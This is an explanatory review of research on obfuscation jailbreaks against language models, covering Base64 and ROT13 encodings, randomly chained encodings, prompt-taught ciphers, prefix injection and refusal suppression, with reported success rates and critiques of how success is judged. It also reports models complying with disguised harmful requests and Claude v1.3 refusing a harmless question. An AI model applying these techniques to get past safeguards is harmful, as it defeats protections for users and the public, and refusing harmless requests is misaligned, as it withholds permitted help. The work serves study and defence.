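# Combining obfuscation techniques against advanced language models: measured success rates and why refusals fail on unusual text

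## Refusal training, text encodings and how attack success is counted

A jailbreak is an altered input that leads a language model to answer a request its developers trained it to refuse. Some jailbreaks argue with the model or ask it to play a role. Others use obfuscation, which keeps the request but changes the text that expresses it. For example, an attacker may write the request in a cipher, translate it or spread it through program code, and rely on the model to recover the meaning. Since 2023, researchers have measured how often obfuscated requests succeed, and whether they succeed more often when an attacker combines two or more techniques in the same request.

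If a model refuses a request in plain English but answers the same request in an encoding such as Base64, refusal training has presumably taught it to respond to familiar forms of text more than to the harm in the request. That interpretation depends on what counts as a successful attack, and published success rates are based on quite different definitions.

### How a model comes to refuse

Language models acquire most of their abilities in pretraining, where developers train them to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports using up to 5.9 trillion tokens at this stage for the Olmo 3 models, a family from the Allen Institute for AI with fully public training data. Text on that scale includes many languages, program code and stray encoded strings as well as ordinary prose, and models presumably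 learn to read them during this training.

A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers use instruction tuning to train it to do so. They usually start with supervised fine-tuning, which *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes as next-token training on pairs of prompts and responses. They then often use preference optimisation, which trains the model towards the better of two responses to the same prompt, or reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers.

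Refusal training happens inside these later stages. Developers include harmful requests among the prompts and supply a refusal as the wanted response. These examples can be a small share of the training data. In Olmo 3, three safety collections supply 89,642 of the 2,268,468 prompts (about 4%) for supervised fine-tuning of the 7-billion-parameter "Think" model, and 11,881 of the 200,000 prompts (about 6%) for preference optimisation. One of the collections, WildJailbreak, includes disguised requests as well as plain ones, but the range of forms in refusal training must still be far narrower than in pretraining.

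Some evidence suggests that models learn to rely on superficial cues from such examples. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) split the usual training refusal into a stock statement ("I can't help with that") and a rationale, and found that the stock statement encourages this reliance. A model that relies on such cues may refuse a harmless question about where to shoot a good photo. Training on the rationales alone reduced these false refusals at a comparable level of safety.

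*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions of a technical question about igniting pyrotechnics. OpenAI's o3 answered one in full and refused the other, which asked for the same information in blunter words. For GPT-5, OpenAI therefore moved away from a choice between full compliance and refusal. The new training multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, each between 0 and 1, so a plainly unsafe answer scores zero however helpful it is. A model trained this way may give a general, harmless answer where an older one would have refused, so the absence of a refusal is now weaker evidence that an attack succeeded.

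Defences other than refusals can also stop a request. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, distinguish defences that alter the model from those that developers add around it, such as a filter, which is a separate classifier that screens inputs, outputs or both. Results for a whole system reflect both kinds of defence. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, switched off the optional safety filter in Google's Gemini interface, reasoning that an attacker would do the same, so their Gemini figures describe the model without that filter.

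### Kinds of obfuscation

Obfuscations differ in which part of the exchange they change. The table applies each kind to the instruction "feed the cat".

| Kind | What changes | Harmless example |
|---|---|---|
| Character-level | Letters, their spelling or their order | srrq gur png |
| Word-level | The choice or order of whole words | cat the feed |
| Translation | The language | füttere die Katze |
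| Code or data format | The structure around the words | {"task": ["feed", "the", "cat"]} |
| Encoded output | The reply, at the user's request | a plain question, with "png" as the answer |

An encoding is an obfuscation that follows a fixed, reversible rule. In *Plentiful Jailbreaks with String Compositions*, Huang (2024) requires each rule *f* to have an inverse *f*⁻¹ such that *f*⁻¹(*f*(*s*)) = *s* for any text *s*, apart from slight differences such as capitals. Huang's 20 rules include Morse code, reversing words and wrapping the text in JSON, a common data format.

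ROT13 and Base64 show how encodings combine. ROT13 moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet and leaves digits alone, so "cat" becomes "png". Base64 takes text three bytes at a time and rewrites each group as four characters from a set of 64, so "cat" becomes "Y2F0". Applying ROT13 first and Base64 second gives "cG5n". The reverse order gives "L2S0", since ROT13 now shifts the letters of the Base64 string. Recovering "cat" means undoing the steps in reverse order. Decoding "L2S0" as Base64 first yields "/d" and a byte that isn't an ordinary letter. A model given a chain of encodings therefore has to carry out each step correctly and in the right order, and an early mistake can corrupt the results of all later steps.

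Unlike an encoding, translation follows no fixed rule, and translating back may give different words. It is still a natural test of refusal training, because the safety data centre on English. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, translated 200 harmful English requests into up to 60 languages. Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct complied with none of the English originals and 13.7% of the translations. Llama 3.3 70B complied more often in English (13.0%) than in translation (5.3%), and Qwen3.5 27B complied with at most 0.5% of requests in either case. A gap between English and other languages is thus common but not universal, and one model's result is a poor guide to another's.

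Unlike the other techniques, encoded output encodes the answer and can leave the request readable, which matters mainly where a filter checks answers.

Persuasion and role play leave the harmful request in view and try to change the model's response to it. For example, a user might claim to be a doctor or ask the model to speak as a villain in a story. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) classifies both separately from obfuscation in its taxonomy of seven attack families. It links obfuscation to "mismatched generalisation", the hypothesis that a model's abilities reach kinds of input that its refusal training does not. Attacks that set one of the model's goals against another ("competing objectives") form a separate family.

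They also had 48 students attack Minerva-7B, a small Italian and English model. Obfuscation had the lowest success rate of the seven attack families, with 13 successes in 139 conversations (9.4%), while requests that used no technique succeeded in 7 of 110 (6.4%). These counts are too small to show a real difference, and a model of that size may be bad at reading ciphers.

### Request sets and judges

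The usual summary of an experiment is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests for which a judge decides that the model complied. In a form close to Huang's,

ASR = (1/|D|) × Σ J(x, M(A(x))), summed over all requests x in D.

Here D is the set of requests, |D| is the number of requests in it, A(x) is request x after the attacker has altered it, M(A(x)) is the model's reply, and J is 1 if the judge finds harmful compliance and 0 otherwise. The experimenter chooses every term in the formula.

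D is most often one of two public sets, AdvBench or HarmBench. AdvBench, from 2023, has 520 harmful instructions and was the most reused set among the 76 papers that Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed in *What Counts as Attack Success?*. HarmBench followed in 2024 with 510 requests: 200 standard ones in the style of AdvBench, 100 for copyrighted text, 100 with a passage of context, and 110 with an image. Studies that use HarmBench don't all use the same requests. Huang tested 320 of them, Hughes and colleagues tested 159, and Neuwinger and colleagues started from the 200 standard ones.

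Some request sets contain requests that are hardly harmful, so a high attack success rate on them is weak evidence about safety. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a set of 160 supposedly forbidden questions on which models complied 31% to 52% of the time with no jailbreak. One question asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten questions on political activities, they judged that only one would clearly break the provider's policy if answered.

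The judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier or another language model with a written rubric. Wan and colleagues compared eight automated judges on the same 1,040 replies from two Llama models to AdvBench requests with a nonsense suffix attached. One of the researchers labelled the replies by hand and found success rates of 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other. The automated judges' rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. Two of them differed on which model was more vulnerable. One gave rates of 1.9% for the newer Llama and 4.4% for the older, while the other gave 7.7% and 3.5%. Much of the second judge's excess came from counting refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons as successes.

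Wan and colleagues acknowledge that a single annotator's labels can also be wrong. But under all eight judges, an attack that edits the model's internals beat the suffix by at least 58 points. So gaps of a few points often depend on which judge is used, but large gaps do not.

Part of the disagreement comes from different definitions of harm. Mazeika and colleagues count a reply as a success if the model clearly attempted the harmful task, even if the resulting code would not run, because they want to measure willingness separately from skill. Hughes and colleagues count any information relevant to the request, however incomplete. Other disagreements are errors, which matter most when true success rates are low. If a judge catches every real success but also flags 3% of harmless replies, a true rate of 1% becomes a reported rate of about 4%.

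Disguising a request makes it even harder to judge whether an attack succeeded. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, found that two judges differed by up to 40 points on requests hidden in program code. One judge, a safety classifier, reacted to harmful wording repeated in the exchange even when the model had produced nothing harmful.

### Counting repeated attempts

Many studies let the attacker try more than once and score a request as broken if any of n attempts succeeds. This is a best-of-n count. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All n attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is

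1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, ten independent attempts have a 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, chance of at least one success. Even a 1% chance per attempt grows to 98% over 392 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues take the figure of 392 from a published comparison in which one method had 392 tries per request and scored 89%, while the other had one try and scored 31%. These scores measure different things, so the gap between them does not show which method is better.

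Much of the success that a paper credits to its technique can come from repetition alone. Chouldechova and colleagues asked Llama 2 7B Chat the 160 questions mentioned above, unaltered, 50 times each, with high randomness in the replies. At least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the questions, whereas earlier researchers had reported 31% for a single try. The 83% overstates the danger because many of the questions were fairly innocent, but it is a baseline that any best-of-50 result should beat.

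Hughes and colleagues used repeated attempts as an attack. They sent each request many times, randomly scrambling letters, changing capitals and adding character noise in each version. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of 2024, complied with 0.6% of the requests when they asked once in plain text. It complied at least once for 41% of requests when they sent 100 altered versions of each, and for 78% when they sent 10,000.

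The simple formula overestimates success after many attempts because some requests are more likely to succeed than others. If every request had the same chance on every attempt, the 41% rate after 100 attempts would imply 1 − 0.59^10, or over 99%, after 1,000, but the observed rate was 78%. Suppose half the requests in a set succeed on 20% of attempts and the other half never do. The average chance is 10%, so the formula predicts that 65% of the set will succeed within ten attempts, but only about 45% will, and no number of attempts will raise that above half. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, accounts for this by calculating each request's chance of success separately and then averaging.

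Biroli also separates the number of altered versions of a prompt from the number of replies sampled for each version, because some versions are more likely to succeed than others and replies to the same version are therefore not independent. When Hughes and colleagues resent a successful prompt, it produced a harmful reply about 20% of the time, far above the success rate of a fresh attempt on most requests.

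Repeated attempts can be nearly identical, because a fixed encoding turns a request into the same string every time, and at temperature 0, where the model always picks its likeliest next token, the reply hardly varies. Zhang and colleagues found that a hundred recorded attempts in their own experiment amounted to one attempt copied a hundred times. They raised the temperature, reran everything, and now recommend checking how many of the replies are distinct. Given M stored replies to a request, k of them successes, they compute the chance that n replies chosen at random include at least one success as 1 − C(M − k, n)/C(M, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Five successes in 100 replies give about 42% for n = 10. The calculation is exact for the stored replies, but it reflects a real attacker's chance of success only if the attempts behind those replies really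 varied.

A judge's errors accumulate in the same way. If its errors were independent, a judge that wrongly flags 3% of replies would wrongly flag at least one reply in a batch of 100 about 95% of the time. Hughes and colleagues reviewed every flagged reply by hand for this reason.

### Replies that make no sense

When a request is heavily encoded, the model often misreads the cipher and returns nonsense or a fluent answer to a different question. Such responses don't fit a two-way split between refusal and success, because the model has neither refused nor helped anyone do harm.

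The crudest judges look for refusal phrases, and they overcount successful attacks when replies are garbled or encoded. A typical phrase list, such as the one in *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026), contains "I'm sorry", "I cannot", "unethical" and a few dozen similar entries. Studies that rely on such a list count a reply as a success if it contains none of them. They therefore count gibberish as a success, along with any refusal written in ROT13, where "I'm sorry" becomes "V'z fbeel". Phrase lists also have trouble with ordinary text from newer models. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that they are less reliable for models that reason at length before answering.

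Trained classifiers can fail here too. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a judge that flagged replies containing only an unknown-token or end-of-text marker, until the researchers removed those replies. Mazeika and colleagues tested candidate judges on random harmless paragraphs, which should never be counted as compliance, and found that many earlier judges were not robust to such checks.

Scoring nonsense as a failed attack is correct, but the resulting success rate doesn't show whether the model would have refused the requests it couldn't read. Suppose 100 encoded requests draw 20 refusals, 5 harmful answers and 75 replies of gibberish. Counting every reply without a refusal phrase as a success would give a rate of 80%, while a careful judge would give 5%. Among the 25 replies that make sense, however, the rate is 20%.

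## The 2023 study that combined simple techniques against GPT-4 and Claude v1.3

In *Jailbroken* (July 2023), Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt combined several simple techniques in the same prompt, each of which succeeded on a minority of harmful requests when used alone. The most successful combination got GPT-4 to give harmful answers to 94% of the requests. The paper also introduced two hypotheses about why refusals fail, competing objectives and mismatched generalisation, which later researchers still use.

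Newer models have replaced the ones in the study. OpenAI released GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo in March 2023, and Anthropic released Claude v1.3 that April. Anthropic retired Claude v1.3 in November 2024, according to its *Model deprecations*, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists March 2026 as the shutdown date of the original GPT-4. The rates below are evidence about early refusal training, but little evidence of how often current models would comply.

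### Requests, replies and labels

The attacker in these tests has roughly the powers of an ordinary chat user, who can rewrite a request but can't inspect the model, edit earlier messages or change the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). The 30 methods include the unaltered request as a control, single techniques, deliberately weakened versions of some of them, and three combinations. Four others are role-play prompts from a jailbreak-sharing website, and two more use a language model to do part of the disguising. One method exceeds these limits by changing the system prompt, and Wei and colleagues ran it only on OpenAI's models, as a comparison.

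The main set has 32 requests, so each one changes a success rate by about 3 percentage points. Half are the harmful examples from OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, and the other half come from Anthropic's published records of attacks on its models. The companies had used examples like these to guide their safety training, so the models should have handled them well.

The researchers checked their first results on a second set of 317 requests. GPT-4 wrote 500 candidates, and the researchers removed near-duplicates and every request that GPT-4 or Claude v1.3 answered when it was written plainly. They didn't look at the remaining requests until they had collected the replies, and they tried only the three methods that had worked best on the first set.

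The main results are based on one reply per request, generated at temperature 0 and labelled by hand. A reply counted as a refusal if it declined to give the harmful content, as compliance if it was harmful and on topic, and as unclear otherwise. GPT-4 complied with five requests written in ROT13, refused seven and gave unclear replies to 20, so a judge that checked only for refusals would have reported a success rate of 78% instead of 16%. In one unclear reply, a model misread a ROT13 question about unlicensed guns and listed websites for fonts.

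The hand labelling is limited because the people who designed the attacks also labelled the replies, and they did not assess whether an answer was accurate or useful. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) scored usefulness as well and found that published jailbreaks usually did substantially worse than first reported. They also tested some newer models, so stricter scoring may not explain the whole drop.

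### Two hypotheses and the techniques built on them

The competing objectives hypothesis is that jailbreaks can exploit conflicts between the goals a single model is trained on, which are to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak that exploits this conflict forces the model to either give the harmful answer or produce a reply that training on the first two goals has made very unlikely.

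For example, an attacker can tell the model to open its reply with an agreeable phrase, a technique that Wei and colleagues call prefix injection. The instruction looks harmless, and training penalises models for refusing harmless instructions, so the model writes the phrase. Its next words depend on that phrase. In ordinary text, "Happy to help, here is the recipe" comes before a recipe far more often than before an apology, so the model tends to answer. In a related technique, refusal suppression, the attacker tells the model not to use the usual wording of a refusal.

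The researchers tested this explanation by changing what each instruction asked for. Prefix injection's success rate on GPT-4 fell from 22% to 6% when they changed the required opening to "Hello!". Refusal suppression fell from 25% to 0% when they reversed its rules to encourage apologies and disclaimers. The added text therefore worked because of its content, not just because it added an instruction. On Claude v1.3, only the refusal suppression comparison is informative (16% against 0%), because prefix injection never succeeded on that model.

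The mismatched generalisation hypothesis starts from the fact that pretraining is broader than refusal training, which leaves a model with abilities that its refusal training never covered. It applies to inputs that the model can follow, thanks to pretraining and instruction tuning, but that lie outside the range of its refusal data. Wei and colleagues expect the model to respond to such inputs "without safety considerations".

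The paper's main example is Base64, which the refusal training data probably did not include. Other examples are other ciphers, translation and splitting a sensitive word into pieces. Beyond obfuscation, the hypothesis also covers techniques that leave the request readable, such as placing it among unrelated tasks or asking for the answer in the style of a particular website.

The three combinations draw on both hypotheses, and each adds something to the one before.

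| Component | Hypothesis it belongs to | Combinations that include it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeable opening phrase | Competing objectives | 1, 2 and 3 |
| Rules against refusal wording | Competing objectives | 1, 2 and 3 |
| Base64 | Mismatched generalisation | 1, 2 and 3 |
| Constraints on writing style | Competing objectives | 2 and 3 |
| Website content in a set format | Mismatched generalisation | 3 |

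### Results for Base64 and the combinations

The next table gives the share of the 32 requests that each model complied with, followed by the share of unclear replies. The rest were refusals.

| Method | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered request | 3% / 3% | 0% / 0% | 3% / 0% |
| Base64 input only | 9% / 3% | 0% / 3% | 0% / 47% |
| Base64 output only | 6% / 0% | 3% / 3% | 0% / 91% |
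| Base64 input and output | 34% / 0% | 38% / 6% | 3% / 91% |
| Combination 1 | 56% / 9% | 66% / 16% | 0% / 100% |
| Combination 2 | 69% / 19% | 84% / 16% | 3% / 97% |
| Combination 3 | 94% / 3% | 81% / 12% | 3% / 97% |

Encoding only the input or only the output achieved little. On GPT-4, encoding only the input succeeded on three requests and encoding only the output on two, compared with one for the plain version and 11 for encoding both. On Claude v1.3, input alone succeeded on none, output alone on one, and both together on 12. Wei and colleagues concluded that encoding the input matters more than encoding the output, but the difference on GPT-4 is a single request, and on Claude v1.3 encoding the output did better by one. The large effect of encoding both is much better supported.

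They explain that effect by noting that the opening of a reply influences whether the rest becomes a refusal, and an opening in Base64 doesn't resemble the start of an ordinary refusal. Prefix injection exploits the same influence, so even the Base64 technique may not be a pure case of mismatched generalisation.

On GPT-4, each added layer raised the success rate. On Claude v1.3, the last layer did not help, and the third combination succeeded on one request fewer than the second. The researchers had developed their methods on 32 requests, but both combinations also had high success rates on 317 requests that the researchers had not seen. The third succeeded on 93% of these with GPT-4 and 87% with Claude, and the second on 86% and 89%.

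The last layer helped less on GPT-4 than the jump from 69% to 94% suggests. On the held-out requests, the gap was 7 points. A repeat of the main test at temperature 1, averaging five replies per request, gave a gap of 10 points (84% against 74%). Much of the original jump came from clearer replies. Between the second and third combinations, GPT-4's unclear replies fell from six to one, and its refusals fell from four to one.

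A combination shows synergy if it succeeds more often than its best part does alone. The first combination does so on both models, since its best part, Base64, succeeded on only 34% of requests on GPT-4 and 38% on Claude. A stricter test compares the combination with sending each part in turn, as an attacker could. On GPT-4, the three parts succeeded on 7, 8 and 11 requests. If those successes were independent, at least one part would work on about 61% of requests, slightly more than the combination's 56%. On Claude, the parts succeeded on 0, 5 and 12 requests, so together they covered at most 17, while the combination succeeded on 21. At least four requests therefore needed the combination.

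Wei and colleagues also counted a request as broken if any of 28 methods succeeded on it. By that measure, every model failed on all 32 requests, even GPT-3.5 Turbo, on which the combinations hardly worked. This best-of-n count across different techniques describes an attacker willing to try all of them.

### How much of the success belongs to encoding

All three combinations contain Base64, and the researchers did not run any of them without it, so the results can't show how much the encoding contributed. Encoding was clearly not essential on GPT-4, where a role-play prompt with no encoded text succeeded on 75% of the main requests and 86% of the held-out ones. That prompt used instructions to be immoral and a fixed label before each answer.

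On Claude v1.3, the single techniques that fell under mismatched generalisation did relatively better. The three highest rates were for splitting up sensitive words (59%), placing the request among unrelated tasks (47%) and Base64 (38%). Unusual text seems to have been a larger part of the problem for Claude than for GPT-4, although only Base64 is strictly an encoding.

The 34% success rate understates how much GPT-4's refusals carried over to Base64. GPT-4 refused 88% of requests when only the input was in Base64, close to the 94% for plain requests, and 66% when the reply had to be in Base64 too. In one of the published examples, it wrote out the decoded request in English and then declined it. Writing out the decoded request may return it to the form in which the model learned to refuse it, though a single example can't establish this. Either way, the refusal training partly carried over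 to Base64, so the hypothesis holds here only to a degree.

The success of these attacks alone cannot confirm the two hypotheses either. Wei and colleagues used the hypotheses to design attacks that worked, which shows that the ideas are useful, but almost any successful attack with an unusual prompt can count as a gap in refusal training. For instance, in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) report that a combination of framing techniques, with no encoding, increased the number of harm categories in which an open OpenAI model complied from one to five out of seven. They attribute this increase to mismatched generalisation.

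The training data of GPT-4 and Claude was secret, so Wei and colleagues could not check what the refusal examples contained, and they describe their confirmation as indirect. In 2025, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* still called their two explanations a "prominent hypothesis" and said the causes were insufficiently understood. Later researchers have tested mismatched generalisation with encodings they invented, and others have proposed rival explanations.

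### Why a more able model can be more exposed

An encoded request can succeed only if the model can read it. With Base64 input and output, 91% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies were unclear and only one request succeeded, the same number as in plain English. Under the three combinations, 97% to 100% of its replies were unclear.

To test whether a model understood the prompts, the researchers used each method to ask a harmless question whose answer was "unicorn". GPT-3.5 Turbo answered incorrectly under every version of Base64 and all three combinations, while GPT-4 was right each time. The low success rates of these attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo were thus a result of poor reading and are not evidence of good refusal training. GPT-4 had learned to follow instructions in Base64 but not to refuse harmful ones as reliably as it did in English, so its greater ability made it more vulnerable to these attacks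 than GPT-3.5 Turbo.

GPT-4's greater ability didn't make it more vulnerable to every attack. The role-play prompt that succeeded on 75% of requests to GPT-4 succeeded on 97% with GPT-3.5 Turbo, and another succeeded on 66% with GPT-3.5 Turbo but 0% with GPT-4. OpenAI had also trained GPT-4 more heavily for safety, and reported that it responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5. Because the two models differ in training as well as ability, comparing them can't isolate the effect of scale.

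It does support the narrower prediction that, as models improve, they will learn to read encodings that earlier ones could not. GPT-4 was unreliable in ROT13, and Wei and colleagues expected that a successor might handle it reliably. Among recent models, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that Claude Opus 4.5 decoded several ciphers that the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 could not. Whether a newly readable cipher becomes a weakness depends on how well the model's refusals extend to it.

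### What targeted training fixed in Claude

Claude v1.3 resisted role play almost completely. Three of the four role-play prompts from the sharing website succeeded on none of the 32 requests, although two of those three succeeded on more than half when used against GPT-4. Wei and colleagues state that all role play failed on Claude, but their table gives a 9% success rate for the fourth prompt, which also asks for a rant and a set phrase before the answer. They cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role play, and such training would explain the result.

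That training seems to have taught Claude to react partly to the role play itself. Under two of the prompts, it failed even the harmless unicorn question, which Wei and colleagues describe as a refusal. This is the opposite of the Base64 failures, since Claude refused an innocent request in a familiar disguise.

Targeted training had protected Claude against a popular family of attacks but not against other kinds. Claude complied with 84% of requests under the second combination, and for every request, at least one method worked. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar limit in newer models, where safety tuning on some kinds of unfinished prompt failed to protect against most of the others.

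### Scale and the case for equally capable safeguards

Wei and colleagues argue that larger models and more data will not solve either problem by themselves. For competing objectives, they place the cause in what training rewards. They point to InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model whose training method GPT-4 built on. Its reinforcement learning stage maximises, in simplified notation,

E[r(x, y) − β ln(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x))] + γ E[ln π(z)].

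Here r(x, y) is the reward for reply y to prompt x, π is the model in training, π₀ is the model before this stage, and z is ordinary pretraining text. The constants β and γ weight the other two terms. The β term penalises replies that the earlier model was unlikely to give, and the γ term rewards the model for still predicting ordinary text well.

If the earlier model would refuse once in 10,000 times after an agreeable opening, and training raises that chance to one half, the penalty for each refusal is β ln(0.5/0.0001), or about 8.5β. If the earlier model already refused one time in ten, the penalty is only about 1.6β. The reward for refusing has to outweigh this penalty, and the same trade-off applies to a larger model. Wei and colleagues suggest that developers may have to bring human values into pretraining itself, so that refusal no longer conflicts with what the model learned first.

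On mismatched generalisation, Wei and colleagues argue that a model's abilities can spread to new kinds of input faster than its refusals. Each new encoding a model can read is another way someone might send a harmful request, and combining encodings multiplies the possibilities. The 20 encodings in Huang's later study, for example, allow 380 ordered pairs and 6,840 ordered triples without repeats. Refusal training can't include examples of them all, so it would have to generalise. Their argument concerns only scale, and they leave open that safety training on a wider range of inputs could narrow the gap. The partial success of GPT-4's refusals in Base64 gives some reason to expect that it could.

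"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" concludes that safeguards may need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, which it calls "safety-capability parity". For example, if a filter built on a weaker model can't decode Base64, it will pass a harmful request and its encoded answer without recognising either, even though the stronger model can read and write Base64. Human reviewers can have the same difficulty with disguised text unless they have tools to decode it.

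Models can also help invent the disguises. In one method, GPT-4 picked out the words in a request that a filter would probably flag, so that the researchers could split them up. In another, the researchers asked each model to disguise a text in a way that it could later understand. Claude v1.3 sometimes chose Base64 without being told to, and GPT-4 once translated a request into Spanish and replaced letters with similar-looking symbols. A list of known encodings may therefore miss some that the model can produce.

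The proposal's condition is necessary, but GPT-4's results show that it isn't sufficient. GPT-4 could read Base64 well enough that none of its replies to the fully encoded requests were unclear, yet it complied with 11 of the 32 requests. A filter as capable as GPT-4 would also need training to recognize harm in the text it decodes, and it could have the same gaps if its developers trained it mostly on plain English.

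## Random chains of encodings against GPT-4o and Claude 3 models

Wei and colleagues built their combinations by hand, and all three contained Base64. In November 2024, Huang, then at the AI-testing company Haize Labs, had a program assemble combinations at random instead. It drew 25 chains of encodings for each of 320 HarmBench requests. On every model tested, more than 80% of the requests succeeded with at least one of their 25 chains. Huang also tried 20 encodings one at a time, and they did about as well, so the high rates don't show that stacking encodings helps.

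### Why reversible rules suit automated testing

For each of the 20 rules, Huang wrote one function that applies it and another that undoes it. A program can then encode a request, send it, decode the reply into ordinary English and pass it to a judge. The same functions work for chains, because the program can undo the rules in reverse order.

Reversibility guarantees only that the program can decode text it encoded itself. If a model makes mistakes while writing an encoded reply, the reply decodes into garbled text, and a judge may score it as a failure even though the model tried to comply.

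The 20 rules allow 7,220 chains of two or three. Some make little sense, such as converting text to binary and then reversing its words. Huang therefore allowed binary and Base64 only after rules that work on whole words, and put formats such as JSON last. If the only restriction were that the three rules that wrap text as Python, JSON or LaTeX must come last, 5,219 chains would remain (17 × 19 pairs and 17 × 16 × 18 triples). The other restriction removes more, but the thousands left are too many to try on every request, so Huang sampled them.

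Each prompt explained the chain to the model. The chain applied to either the request or the reply, and the other had at most one rule. The models answered at temperature 0, and GPT-4o mini judged the replies using HarmBench's instructions.

### Success within 25 attempts

At least one of the 25 chains succeeded for 83.8% of requests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 87.5% on Claude 3 Haiku, 91.2% on Claude 3 Opus, and 88.1% on both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. These rates correspond to between 268 and 292 of the 320 requests, a narrow range for models of such different ability.

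Most single attempts failed, and the high success rates came from trying many chains. Huang calls these retries "crucial". By the best-of-n formula, a method that succeeds on 7% of independent attempts will succeed at least once in 25 attempts about 84% of the time. Some requests are easier to break than others, so the true average success rate per attempt for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably somewhat above 7%.

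The judge's false alarms also accumulate over repeated attempts. If each reply independently had a 3% chance of a false alarm, 53% of requests would have at least one within 25 attempts. Missed successes affect the results less, because another attempt at the same request may still succeed. The published rates are therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

Huang had reason to expect false alarms, because a month earlier Huang, Li and Tang (2024), in *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning*, had found that a language model judging alone produced a high proportion of them. They therefore had people review every reply it flagged, but Huang's own paper mentions no such review. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports that the best set of automated judges its developers tried still flagged 37.9% of safe replies to jailbreak attempts as harmful. The developers had tuned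 the set to miss as little harm as possible, which raises that figure, but they also found that encoded and otherwise unusual replies are harder for both software and trained people to assess.

### Pooled single encodings did about as well

Before sampling chains, Huang tested each of the 20 rules alone and counted a request as broken if any of them succeeded. Many rules had low success rates, but on every model the full set broke far more requests than the best single rule.

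Huang describes the success rates of the pool and the chains as "comparable", although the chains had 25 attempts and the pool only 20. The extra attempts gave the chains an advantage, since a method that succeeds on 7% of independent attempts would succeed on about 77% of requests within 20 attempts and 84% within 25. If chaining made an encoding much more effective, the chains' success rate should have been clearly higher. Huang concludes that a random chain may be, on average, about as effective as a single rule.

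The pool does so well because different encodings succeed on different requests. Two rules that each succeed on 10% of requests reach 20% together if those requests don't overlap, but only 10% if they are the same. Developers may therefore have to train against many encodings separately instead of relying on one general defence. This variety also makes chains useful to an attacker even if each is no stronger than a single rule, because the attacker runs out of single rules after 20 attempts but still has thousands of chains to try.

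The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of chain length, because the prompts also differed in how they encoded the request and the reply. The single-rule prompts applied the same rule to both, while the chained prompts applied a chain to one and at most a single rule to the other. Wei and colleagues had found that Base64 worked far better on both sides than on either alone, so the single rules may have had an advantage that hid some benefit of chaining. Huang also doesn't report separate rates for chains of two and three rules. The experiment is good evidence that variety helps, but it doesn't measure the effect of adding more rules to a chain.

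Later experiments also found that trying a variety of ciphers raises the success rate. *MetaCipher* (2025) tested 21 ciphers, each used alone, on 12 models with the 520 AdvBench requests. For every model that answers without a separate reasoning stage, more than 93% of requests succeeded with at least one cipher. Models that reason first mostly resisted better, and the success rate against the most resistant, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was 45%.

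*Three Minds, One Legend* (2025) covers both single and stacked ciphers. Against OpenAI's o4-mini, 1,287 of 1,583 requests succeeded at least once, but only 469 succeeded with three or more different ciphers. Most of the successful requests therefore worked with only one or two ciphers, and an attacker who tried only a few ciphers would have missed many of them. The paper also reports that making the prompts more complex reduced success past a certain point, which is evidence that deeper stacking doesn't always help.

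### Encodings that the model learns from the prompt

All of Huang's 20 rules are either well known or easy to describe. Huang and colleagues instead made up new encodings and taught them to the model in the prompt, a method they call bijection learning. A bijection is a one-to-one mapping, so the encoding is reversible. For example, if *c* becomes *q*, *a* becomes *m* and *t* becomes *z*, then "cat" becomes "qmz". There are about 4 × 10²⁶ ways to rearrange the alphabet, and other versions replace letters with numbers. A model is very unlikely to have seen any particular random mapping in training, so it has to work from the explanation in the prompt.

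The next table compares both methods on the same 320 HarmBench requests. The last column gives the success rate when Huang and colleagues pooled 11 encodings from earlier research, including Base64, ROT13 and Morse code.

| Model | Random chains | Taught encodings | 11 older encodings, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83.8% (25 attempts) | 86.3% (20 attempts) | 20.9% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 91.2% (25) | 78.1% (20) | 27.8% |
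| Claude 3 Haiku | 87.5% (25) | 82.1% (20) | 39.7% |
| GPT-4o | 88.1% (25) | 59.1% (40) | 28.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.1% (25) | 64.1% (36) | 15.3% |

The table can't show whether chains or taught encodings are stronger. Only an automated judge scored the chains. For the taught encodings, human reviewers counted a reply as harmful only if it was practical, relevant, seriously harmful, factually correct and specific. The replies to the chains would probably have scored lower under those rules.

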